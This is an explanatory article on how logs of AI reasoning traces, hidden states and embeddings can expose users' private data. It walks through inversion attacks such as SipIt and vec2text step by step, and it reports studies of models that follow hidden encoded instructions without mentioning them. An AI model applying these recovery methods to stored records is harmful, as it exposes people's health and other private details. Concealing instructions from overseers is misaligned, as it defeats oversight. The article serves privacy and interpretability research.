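# Keeping records of AI reasoning without keeping the content: hashes, hidden states and separated access

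## What AI reasoning leaves behind and what makes a record reconstructive

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Companies, hospitals and public offices run these models as assistants and, as with other software, keep logs, which are timed records of what the system received and did. An assistant's log can hold whole conversations, and people tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages. An operator who keeps logs to show later what the system did, and why, therefore also stores users' private text.

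To keep less, an operator can replace the text with a hash, a short value computed from the text that changes if anyone alters the text. It can also keep a score, a summary, or an encrypted copy that only certain people can open. Or it can keep the numbers the model computed on the way to its answer, which no human can read directly. How private each record is depends on how much of the conversation someone could recover from it, not on whether it is text. Judging that requires knowing what an assistant produces while it works.

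### One question and what it leaves behind

Suppose a woman types into a health assistant, "I'm 47 and HIV-positive. Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" The operator's software puts its own standing instructions before her question, sometimes adds facts from her account, and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the model.

A program called a tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, so her question is roughly 16 tokens. Anyone with the vocabulary list can turn the numbers back into words, so a log of token numbers preserves the text.

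For each token, the model looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector at every position, called a hidden state or activation, that draws on the positions before it. The hidden state at "tablets" therefore reflects "HIV-positive", and deleting only the hidden states at the sensitive word would not remove the diagnosis. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

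Many current models use part of this output for a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text the model writes for itself before its answer. Here the trace might begin, "The user is 47 and has HIV, so the tablets are probably antiretrovirals." The assistant may also call tools. It might fetch her medication list from one program and send the drug names to another that checks for interactions, and each call leaves behind its arguments and result. If it searches a library of drug leaflets, it will often compute an embedding of her question, a single vector that represents the whole question and lets the search software find leaflets on similar subjects. (Engineers also use "embedding" to mean a token's starting vector.) The answer comes last, and it might mention neither her age nor her diagnosis: "Check with your pharmacist first, and don't take it for more than a few days."

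Common logging formats already have fields for much of this. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared formats for software logs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for the instructions, the messages to and from the model, the search query, and the arguments and results of tool calls. It also has fields for metadata such as the model's name, the token counts and a conversation identifier. The document warns that the message fields are "likely to contain sensitive information" and tells the makers of logging tools to leave content out unless the operator opts in. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, with only a reference in the log. It leaves the format of that reference as a to-do item. OpenTelemetry has since moved these fields to a separate repository.

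The fields for a model call do not include hidden states, which the program making the call normally does not see. Hidden states disappear from memory once the model has finished with them, unless someone saves them.

### Who wants the record

An engineer at the operator who wants to know why a request failed at 09:14 can usually find out from the model's name, an error code and a token count. A safety team that wants to know whether the assistant gives dangerous advice, and to how many people, needs the content of many conversations or something computed from it. Some of that work uses hidden states, because a probe, a small classifier that reads them, can detect signs of a factual error or of an attempt to manipulate the model. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside safety auditors may receive hidden states for this purpose, and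 that companies which split one model across several machines routinely send them from one party to another.

An auditor checking the operator's conduct asks whether the log is complete and unaltered, which has little to do with this particular woman. If she falls ill and sues, a court needs the exact words the assistant gave her and some reason to believe the record of them is accurate. She may ask what the operator holds about her, why the assistant answered as it did, and whether the operator deleted the conversation when she told it to.

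The log that reveals her diagnosis is also her best evidence if the advice was bad, so deleting everything immediately is a poor solution even for her.

### Private facts in the reasoning trace

Deleting the prompt but keeping the reasoning trace can still preserve the prompt's content, because models tend to write down the facts they are working with, whether or not the answer mentions them. The trace is also the nearest thing to an explanation, which is a reason to keep it. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) notes that operators commonly log traces, show them on developers' dashboards and store them in analytics systems.

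*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow an instruction to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of a user's real data. The researchers made up 20 user profiles of 26 fields each, including name, age and health conditions, and asked models in eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant table, whether to share a particular field. Eight reasoning models still put at least one real value into 19% to 78% of their traces, with six of the eight between 49% and 55%. Most used a placeholder less than 1% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, the most compliant, used one about 5% of the time.

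Green and colleagues examined 100 leaking traces by hand and classed about three quarters of the leaks as plain recollection, as when a question concerns the user's age and the model writes the age down. When the researchers lengthened the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of traces using private data rose by about 12 percentage points on average, while the privacy of the answers improved by about 10 points. Checking only the answers would therefore have missed the increased use of private data in the traces.

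Newer models show the same difference between trace and answer. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, placed three invented personal records in the prompt, with HIV among the possible diagnoses, and a rule that the logged-in user may see only their own record. In all four model families with a reasoning mode, protected data appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, an open model, rarely revealed protected data in its answers but exposed a record in either the trace or the answer in half its replies. The smaller Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

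A trace can also contain private facts that nobody typed. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 synthetic tasks in which no single tool result reveals the sensitive fact, but two or more together do. With reasoning switched on, four models produced 4,000 pairs of trace and answer. The sensitive conclusion appeared in both trace and answer in 2,855 pairs, in the answer alone in 402, and in the trace alone in 440, or 11%. Suppose the woman had left out her diagnosis, but the assistant had inferred it in its trace from a clinic appointment in her calendar and a drug on her medication list. An operator who redacted her prompt and kept the trace would still have saved the diagnosis.

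Summarizing a model's reasoning does not reliably remove confidential information. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password to unauthorized users, but the reasoning summaries from its API often contained the password.

Developers can reduce how much private information reasoning traces disclose. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions inside the trace. Scores on privacy benchmarks rose by up to 51.9 percentage points, though the models sometimes got worse at their tasks. In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) adjusted QwQ-32B's hidden states during use, which cut the share of its traces with improper disclosures from 72.7% to 59.5%. Most of its traces still contained improper disclosures, so nobody should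 log a trace on the assumption that it is clean.

These percentages do not measure how often leaks happen in ordinary use, because the data are synthetic and the tests give a model secrets and then ask about them. Both Otroshi Shahreza and Qiao and colleagues caution against reading their results as real-world frequencies. For a log, though, accidental leaks are only part of the problem. To answer the woman's question about a drug interaction, a careful assistant has to consider her HIV medication, and a good trace will mention it. The log will then contain her diagnosis even though the assistant made no mistake.

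### How large the records are

The smallest Llama 3 model in the 2024 paper has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a vector of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, storing one token's hidden states across all layers takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes. The table shows the same calculation for a prompt of 4,112 tokens, the length of a medical consultation that Dong and colleagues used in one of their tests.

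| What the operator keeps | Per token | For 4,112 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit hash of the whole text | none | 32 bytes |
| The text itself | about 4 bytes | about 16 kB |
| Hidden states from one layer | 8,192 bytes | about 34 MB |
| Hidden states from all 32 layers | 262,144 bytes | about 1.08 GB |

In a real log, field names and timestamps might bring the text closer to 20 kB. Even the woman's short question of 16 tokens produces about 4 MB of hidden states.

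Storage is a practical reason not to save every hidden state. Batra and colleagues estimate that one layer's hidden states in a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 MB per example, at 2,000 tokens and four bytes a number, or some 240 GB for their 3,714 examples. To reduce this, they suggest sampling layers, averaging the vectors or halving the precision. A team that keeps hidden states will therefore probably keep only a few layers.

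The size of hidden states is also a reason to doubt that they are a reduced or anonymized form of the text. Identifying one token out of 128,000 takes 17 bits, while the hidden state for that token in a single layer has 65,536 bits. The extra capacity alone doesn't prove that the token can be recovered, since a model could in principle use it for other information, but Dong and colleagues did recover most of that 4,112-token prompt from one middle layer.

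### Five degrees of disclosure

A record is reconstructive if someone with realistic means can use it to recover the content, or the sensitive part of the content. "Recover" can mean at least five things here.

The plainest kind of reconstruction is recovering the exact text. For example, someone could recover "I'm 47 and HIV-positive. Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?" word for word from the token numbers.

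A record can also preserve meaning. The summary "middle-aged patient with HIV asks about an anti-inflammatory" shares almost no wording with what she wrote, but she would be just as unhappy to see it made public. Tests that count matching words can miss this kind of disclosure completely.

A record may also reveal only a single sensitive attribute. A topic label of "HIV medication" does this. A logged tool call naming an antiretroviral drug would give the reader a strong suspicion but not certainty, because some people take such drugs to prevent infection. Very little text is needed to reveal such an attribute. Otroshi Shahreza asked models for facts derived from a protected record, such as whether a patient had any mental-health diagnosis, then repeated the question with the relevant field changed to detect lucky guesses. Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, answered correctly for both versions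 in 26% of pairs with reasoning off and 91% with it on. The replies could be a single word or number, with no name or file number for a filter to catch.

Some records let a reader confirm a guess even though the reader can't extract anything from them. If an employer already suspects that an employee has HIV, a yes reveals the diagnosis as fully as reading it would. When Otroshi Shahreza asked Apertus whether a named person's recorded diagnosis was a particular disease, both sizes of the model answered correctly 93% of the time. A bare hash allows confirmation without any model, since someone who can guess the whole prompt can compute its hash and compare the two.

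The last is linking, which means working out that two records belong to the same person, perhaps without knowing what either contains. On Monday the woman asks about ibuprofen. On Thursday she uses the same account to ask for help with a letter to her landlord, which she signs with her name. The shared account number links her name to the diagnosis, and matching hashes or very similar embeddings might do the same.

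### It depends on who is looking

Each of these degrees depends on what a person already knows as well as on the record. Let *b* be what the person knows beforehand, *r* the record and *a* the sensitive attribute. The record discloses *a* to that person to the extent that P(*a* | *r*, *b*), the probability they should give *a* after seeing the record, differs from P(*a* | *b*), the probability they gave it before.

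In the same Swiss test, Qwen3 32B with reasoning on checked the patient's file before declining to discuss it, so it refused the mental-health question for 75% of patients who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who had none. Suppose an operator deletes all the text and keeps the label "refused". A reader who knows which patient the question concerned can still use the label to estimate the chance of a psychiatric diagnosis. If they had put it at 50%, they should raise it to 75%, and if they had put it at 10%, they should raise it to 25%. A reader who already knew the diagnosis still learns that someone asked about the patient's mental health.

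The log entry for the woman's question works the same way. A stranger can learn almost nothing from an entry with only a time, an account number and the name of the interaction checker. A colleague who saw her at the keyboard at 09:14 can tell that the entry is hers. If it also lists the drugs entered into the checker, the colleague can work out her diagnosis, or something very close to it, even though her name has been removed from the log.

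Access to the model is also a form of prior knowledge. Dong and colleagues consider one attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and another who does not. The attacker with the weights can search for an input that reproduces the stored hidden states, without knowing what people usually ask. The attacker without them has to run their own texts through the model, collect the resulting hidden states and train a second model to turn hidden states back into text. This works less well when the attacker's texts differ from the victim's. If the model is openly published, like Llama 3, anyone who obtains the file of hidden states can also download the weights. The company that owns a private model holds its weights and often keeps the log as well.

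## Why stored hidden states amount to stored text

Someone who has a model's weights can try to recover a prompt by running the model on different inputs until one reproduces the stored hidden states. A match would prove very little if many prompts led to the same hidden states, and there are reasons to expect that many would. One operation inside each layer rescales vectors to a standard size, so two vectors that differ only in size come out the same. Another operation, attention, blends information from many positions into one vector. After 32 layers, it seems plausible that the exact wording is gone and only something like the gist remains.

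*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that hidden states preserve the wording of the prompt. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind Llama and most other chat models. Such a model is almost surely injective, which means that two different prompts give two different hidden states at the last token. "Almost surely" means that models with exceptions are mathematically possible, but the probability of getting one by the usual random process is zero.

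Different prompts can still produce different hidden states even though some of the model's operations merge vectors. A finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only a finite number of prompts, and each prompt enters the model as its own set of vectors. Two prompts become indistinguishable only if the layers map their two sets to exactly the same point, which does not follow from the layers being able to merge some vectors.

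### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

Take two different prompts, *s* and *s′*. Whether they collide, meaning that they end in the same last-token hidden state, depends on the model's weights, which the proof writes as θ. If *r*(*s*; θ) is the last-token hidden state for *s*, the squared distance between the two hidden states is

*h*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s′*; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide wherever *h*(θ) = 0. The proof has to show that developers have no chance of ending up with such weights. It assumes that hidden states depend very smoothly on the weights and that training starts from random weights, and it then shows that training does not push the weights into a collision.

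Mathematicians call the required kind of smoothness real-analytic. Roughly, a function is real-analytic if its behaviour in any small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, but a function that stays flat for a stretch and then starts to rise is not. A transformer consists of sums, products, exponentials and similar operations, so *h* is real-analytic too. It therefore cannot be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. Otherwise its zeros take up no volume, just as the curve where *x*² − *y* is zero takes up no area in the plane.

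So either the two prompts collide for every choice of weights, or the weights that make them collide take up no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the prompts don't collide. If the prompts differ in their final token, they choose weights that pass that token's starting vector straight through to the end. If only earlier tokens differ, they choose weights that make attention copy the first differing token to the last position. In both cases the two hidden states differ, so the weights that make the prompts collide take up no volume.

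Developers start training from random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve or a uniform distribution. Both distributions have a density, meaning they spread probability over volume and put none of it on a single point or an infinitely thin surface. The weights that produce a collision lie on such surfaces, so the random starting weights have no chance of being among them.

Training changes the weights in many small steps but leaves the probability of a collision at zero. Each step of gradient descent, the standard training method, replaces θ with θ − η∇*L*(θ), where *L* measures the model's error, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that such a step can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume. The weights therefore still have a density after any finite number of steps. The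 proof covers step sizes between 0 and 1 and any choice of training examples at each step.

The argument so far covers one pair of prompts. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so there are finitely many pairs. For each pair, the set of parameter values that give both prompts the same hidden state has zero volume, and combining finitely many such sets still gives zero volume. A trained model therefore almost surely gives each prompt up to that length a different hidden state.

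Nikolaou and colleagues admit some exceptions. Anyone can build a colliding model on purpose, for instance by giving two vocabulary tokens the same starting vector, or by giving two prompt positions the same position vector and adjusting the other weights to hide the difference. The proof does not cover quantization (rounding numbers so that they take up fewer bits) or components that lack the required smoothness, though Nikolaou and colleagues found that all the activation functions in modern language models have it.

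Rounding is the exception that matters for a log, because every computer rounds. One Llama 3 hidden state has 65,536 bits, enough for about 3,900 tokens at 17 bits per token. Beyond that length there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, so some prompts must share one. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether two texts that people would write ever share a hidden state.

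Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a large mixed collection of text and Python code, and compared the last-token hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. The models included Llama-3.1-8B and members of the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

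They then searched harder for a collision. They took the ten prompts whose hidden states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting hidden states. By their count, they compared more than 343 billion pairs each for GPT-2 Small and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and again found no collisions. They also found none after rounding the weights to four bits.

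An operator might instead round the stored hidden states to save space. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen models. With hidden states at full precision or rounded to eight bits per number, no two prompts in large test sets produced the same hidden state. At four bits, a modest number did, mostly in the deeper layers. That offers little protection, because someone who finds two prompts that fit a stored hidden state still knows the original was one of them.

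### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Someone can know that only one prompt fits a stored hidden state without knowing which prompt it is. Nikolaou and colleagues count 128,255 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary, which allows about 10^102 different prompts of 20 tokens, too many for anyone to try.

The SipIt algorithm recovers text from hidden states one token at a time. It can do this because the hidden state at each position depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. An attacker can therefore identify the first token without knowing the later ones, then use it to identify the second, and so on.

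Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, "take", "HIV" and "ibuprofen", and each of its hidden states is two numbers. A log holds the hidden states for a two-word prompt, (0.8, 0.1) at the first position and (0.3, 0.6) at the second. An attacker runs the model on one candidate after another and compares the resulting hidden states with the logged ones.

| Position | Text tried | Hidden state at that position | Same as in the log? |
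|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take | (0.2, 0.5) | no |
| 1 | HIV | (0.8, 0.1) | yes |
| 2 | HIV take | (0.7, 0.7) | no |
| 2 | HIV HIV | (0.1, 0.2) | no |
| 2 | HIV ibuprofen | (0.3, 0.6) | yes |

The attacker has recovered "HIV ibuprofen" in five runs. The worst case was six, three for each position, compared with nine possible two-word prompts. The difference is small here, but it grows with longer prompts because each added token adds a fixed number of runs to the worst case and multiplies the number of possible prompts. For a 20-token prompt and Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary, the worst case is 20 × 128,255, or about 2.6 million runs, compared with about 10^102 possible prompts.

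In practice, SipIt tries only a small part of the vocabulary for each token it recovers, because it uses the gradient to decide which candidates to try first. The gradient indicates how to change a candidate so that its hidden state moves closer to the stored one. With Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt tried an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary, or about 270 candidates, per recovered token.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. It recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt on one A100, a common data-centre chip. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method does not depend on English being predictable. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took 65 minutes per prompt, and an older method that searches for prompts with gradients recovered none. On two larger models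 with their weights rounded to four bits, SipIt recovered every token of 50 prompts of 10 tokens, taking an average of 112 seconds with Mistral-7B and 549 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B.

At the Llama rate of 55 seconds per token, recovering the roughly 16 tokens of the woman's question to the health assistant would take about 15 minutes. If the log also holds the hidden states for the reasoning trace, the attacker can recover the trace by the same method, because the model computes hidden states for its own output in the same way as for the prompt.

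Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still finds the right token when the stored numbers contain small errors, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position.

### What an attacker needs

Nikolaou and colleagues describe hidden states as "the prompt in disguise" and argue that operators who store them should have the same data-protection duties as those who store prompts. In *Literature Review*, a personal blog post about the paper, the writer accepts the proof but objects to this conclusion. The writer points out that the search to recover a prompt takes time for every token, so for a massive dataset there is still a gap between "mathematically invertible" and "practically exposed".

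This is a fair objection to the idea that someone could cheaply turn a whole archive back into text. At the Llama rate, and ignoring the extra computation that long prompts need, a 4,112-token prompt would occupy one chip for more than two and a half days. But the objection is much less reassuring for the woman with the HIV question, because an employer or a former partner who wants to know what she asked has to recover only one short conversation and can wait 15 minutes.

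A more important limit is that SipIt needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. If an operator keeps only the last token's hidden state, perhaps because a probe needs nothing else, the attacker has nothing to compare the earlier tokens with. The theorem implies that one hidden state is enough to identify the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of doing this to future work in their ICLR 2026 paper.

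A single last-token hidden state can still confirm a guess at the whole prompt, much as a bare hash can. Anyone with the weights can run the model on the guessed prompt and compare the resulting hidden state with the stored one.

### Long prompts and closed models

Dong and colleagues had recovered much longer prompts a few months earlier, but without guaranteeing an exact match. Their attack for someone with the weights works on all positions at once. It starts with a placeholder vector for each token and runs them through the model's layers. It measures how far the resulting hidden states are from the stored ones and adjusts the placeholders to reduce the difference. After up to 50,000 rounds, it replaces each placeholder with the token whose starting vector is most similar.

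This method recovered 53% of 479 short texts exactly from the second of Llama 2's 32 layers. In deeper layers, the adjustments became so large that they led the search away from the correct text. Dong and colleagues therefore built each placeholder from about 4,000 fixed directions and adjusted only the amount of each, within set bounds. This version recovered 27% of the texts exactly from layer 24 and 4% from the last layer.

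Exact recovery is a strict standard for a long text, so Dong and colleagues also report an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of the original tokens that were found. The 4,112-token medical consultation scored 86.88 when recovered from the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With the best settings, the 25 longest prompts in each of two medical datasets averaged about 97. None of these texts was recovered perfectly, but typical mistakes were "boyfriend" for "friend" or a stray word in another language, and a reader could easily follow the patient's story. Exact recovery was more common with Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, where they recovered between half and two thirds of the long coding prompts without error.

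An attacker without the weights can first check whether the model is a modified version of an open one. Dong and colleagues could do this almost perfectly for three well-known models. The attacker can then train a copy and run the same attack on it. This worked poorly, with F1 scores of about 43 at best, because small differences between the copy and the real model led the search to the wrong tokens.

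Training a separate model to translate hidden states into text worked much better. The translator exactly recovered 61% of texts that were similar to its training data and averaged 26 tokens, with an F1 score of 97. When Dong and colleagues trained it on about 9,500 general-purpose prompts, it still scored about 82 on prompts of roughly 1,000 tokens. It produced nothing meaningful for prompts about programming, which were too different from its training data.

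Keeping the weights secret therefore protects unusual text more than ordinary text. The woman's question is in everyday English and mentions a common painkiller, so an attacker could easily find similar questions to train on. The translator's errors are harder to notice than those of the attack that uses the weights. Its output is fluent but sometimes leaves out whole sentences, whereas the other attack tends to leave visible nonsense where it fails.

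### Four defences

Dong and colleagues tested whether altering the hidden states would stop the translator. They used mental-health prompts and the middle layer of the same Llama 3 model. To see how much damage each defence did, they gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Defence | Effect on the model | Effect on the translator |
|---|---|---|
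| Rounding the model to 8 or 4 bits | Slightly worse at 4 bits, unchanged at 8 | Almost none |
| Setting 70% or more of the numbers to zero at random | Close to guessing | Recovered text still more than 70% similar to the original |
| Adding random noise to the tokens' starting vectors | Below 40% with moderate noise, close to guessing with heavy noise | Almost none with moderate noise, blocked with heavy noise |
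| Adding noise to the hidden states with a differential-privacy method | Slightly worse with light noise, close to useless with heavy noise | None with light noise, some recovery even when the model was close to useless |

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about the data behind it. The limit is set by ε, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 5,000, the model lost little of its ability and the translator did as well as before. People usually aim for an ε of about 1 to 10 in other uses of differential privacy, so 5,000 guarantees almost no privacy.

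The attack that uses the weights was more fragile and recovered nothing meaningful even with the least differential-privacy noise that Dong and colleagues tried. But an attacker who has the weights can also train a translator, so this fragility doesn't protect the operator of an open model.

These tests set a stricter condition than a log would. Dong and colleagues considered companies that split a model across several machines, where the next machine has to continue the computation from the altered hidden states. An operator keeping a log could let the model finish its work on the original hidden states and add noise just to the logged copy, which would only have to be good enough for a probe. The results show that light noise and ordinary rounding don't block the translator. They leave open whether an operator could add enough noise to block it and still use the log, because Dong and colleagues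 did not measure how well probes work on noisy hidden states.

Dong and colleagues recommend running the whole model inside hardware that hides its memory from whoever operates the machine. This protects hidden states while the model is running, but not a copy that the operator then writes to an ordinary log.

### Which words come back most reliably

Even a partly successful attack may reveal a diagnosis, and sensitive words seem to be among the easiest to recover. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied a method that, like SipIt, works through the prompt one token at a time and needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. It adjusts a placeholder vector until the hidden state it produces matches the stored one, then finds the nearest real tokens and tests them one by one.

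With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. In most of the earlier failures, the right token was on the list but too far down.

The method failed mostly on very common words and punctuation marks, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their starting vectors lie close together, so a slight inaccuracy in the placeholder is enough to make the method pick the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits have vectors further from their neighbours, and the method almost never got them wrong. In the woman's question, it would be more likely to miss "with" than "HIV" or "47".

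An attacker can also check whether the method has worked without seeing the original text. After choosing a token, they run the model on it and measure how far the result is from the stored hidden state. In recovered prompts with an error, the total difference was about ten billion times larger than in those without one. An attacker who finds a mistake can go back to that position and try more candidates.

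The study covers only GPT-2 Small and English prompts of 10 tokens, and it tests no defences. Whether common words are also the weak point in larger models is still an open question. Słowikowski and Majewski also ran SipIt on 100 of the same prompts, and it recovered all of them. SipIt took 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of their own method took about 31 seconds, so an attacker would not choose the new method.

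### Describing a hidden state in words

Researchers have built tools that turn hidden states into plain English so they can find out what a model is doing. But these plain-English explanations will often reveal what the user wrote.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about hidden states. The user types a question preceded by a few placeholder symbols. As the oracle processes the question, the software adds the stored hidden states to the oracle's own vectors at those symbols, and the oracle answers in ordinary text. Each oracle was trained on about a million examples. Some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were questions about the instructions an assistant had received. In a third group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the hidden states, which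 is itself a form of text recovery. Training an oracle for a model of 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

Karvonen and colleagues mostly tested whether oracles could expose things that a model had learned to hide. In one test, the prompt contained an extra, encoded instruction, which the model followed without mentioning it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internal states. It did worse with secret words that models had learned in training and that did not appear in the prompt, naming the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the earlier methods.

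*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts hidden states into words without needing a question. One copy of the model under study receives a single hidden state and describes it in a few short paragraphs. A second copy tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The finished tools captured between 60% and 80% of the variation among hidden states.

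This training doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another model's summaries of ordinary texts. The resulting descriptions named the text's subject and style and often indicated what the model was about to write, such as its next rhyme. They also mentioned user traits that could be inferred from the context, including gender and occupation. Some quoted whole sentences from the input. A description has fewer than 500 tokens, so it could not reproduce a long conversation, but the woman's question would fit into it many times over.

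Each description comes from a single hidden state, so this method partly fills the gap that SipIt leaves. An operator who keeps only the last-token hidden state makes exact recovery much harder, but someone with a suitable tool may still learn that the conversation was about HIV medication, which is what the user wanted to keep private. The tool has to match the model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released finished versions for several popular open models.

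The descriptions are often wrong in their details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims about the input "at a substantial rate", which stayed about the same throughout training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a description containing the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, included the name of a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Most false claims were close to the real subject, and claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations.

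Oracles also produce fabricated answers, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found harder to spot. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percentage points. They suggest that an oracle can use the question to produce a plausible answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the user has HIV, a "yes" may come from the question as much as from the hidden state.

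These tools make things up, which makes them less useful to an attacker, but a log that holds hidden states at many positions gives the attacker a way to check their claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Errors can also cause harm. A description of the woman's question might correctly say that it concerns a chronic infection but wrongly name hepatitis, and anyone who believed it would think she had an illness she doesn't have.

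## What stored embeddings reveal, and whether noise protects them

An embedding is a single vector for a whole passage, whereas a conversation produces thousands of hidden states. The health assistant's search returns the drug leaflets whose embeddings are closest to that of the woman's question. Developers train embedding models for this purpose, typically on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a page that answers it. Training moves the vectors of each pair closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

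An embedding is the same size however long the passage is. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers, or about 6 kB at four bytes each, for one word or for several pages. This makes it more plausible than with hidden states that the wording is gone, and an operator might delete the text, keep the vectors and regard this as data minimisation (holding no more personal data than a task requires). Elaasar and Lopes (2026) write in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that people commonly assume an embedding captures the meaning of a text and discards its surface form. Even if that were true, it would give the woman little protection, because part of the meaning of her question is that she has HIV.

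### Guess, compare, correct

The best-known attack on embeddings is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced. The attacker has a stolen embedding and can send texts of their own to the model that produced it, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can. They don't need the model's weights. The attack has four steps:

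1. **First guess.** A language model trained on millions of texts and their embeddings reads the stolen vector and writes a text that might have produced it.
2. **Re-embedding.** The attacker sends this guess to the embedding model and gets its vector.
3. **Comparison.** The attacker subtracts the guess's vector from the stolen one. The difference indicates how the guess is wrong.
4. **Correction.** A second language model receives both vectors, the difference and the wording of the guess, and writes a better guess.

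The attacker then returns to step 2 with the new guess, and stops after a set number of rounds or when the guesses no longer get closer. If the first guess at the woman's question is "Can HIV patients take painkillers?", its vector will be close to the stolen one but won't match it. The corrector has learned from many examples which wording changes remove such a difference.

Most of the accuracy comes from repeating the correction step. In the 2023 tests on 32-token passages embedded with GTR-base, an open embedding model, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and following several candidate texts at once raised this to 92%. Morris and colleagues concluded that embeddings need the same protection as raw text.

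In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) reran the attack with the released models and recovered 94% in the same setting. They recovered only 4.8% from an older OpenAI embedding model, for which Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% exact recovery of 32-token texts. Morris and colleagues had never released the attack model they trained for that length, so Seputis and colleagues had to use one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens.

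A long document is much safer from Vec2text than a short question. The attack works best on texts about as long as those it was trained on, and long texts are harder to recover. Both teams recovered about 8% of 81-token passages exactly, although the F1 score for individual tokens was still 84 out of 100. On news and scientific texts of about 127 tokens, Seputis and colleagues got BLEU scores between 8 and 15 out of 100. (BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share.)

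Seputis and colleagues also tested the attacks on embeddings of passwords from a 2015 leak. Passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture. The attack on the OpenAI model still recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, without training specifically on passwords. The attack on GTR-base recovered none.

### Short questions in commercial embeddings

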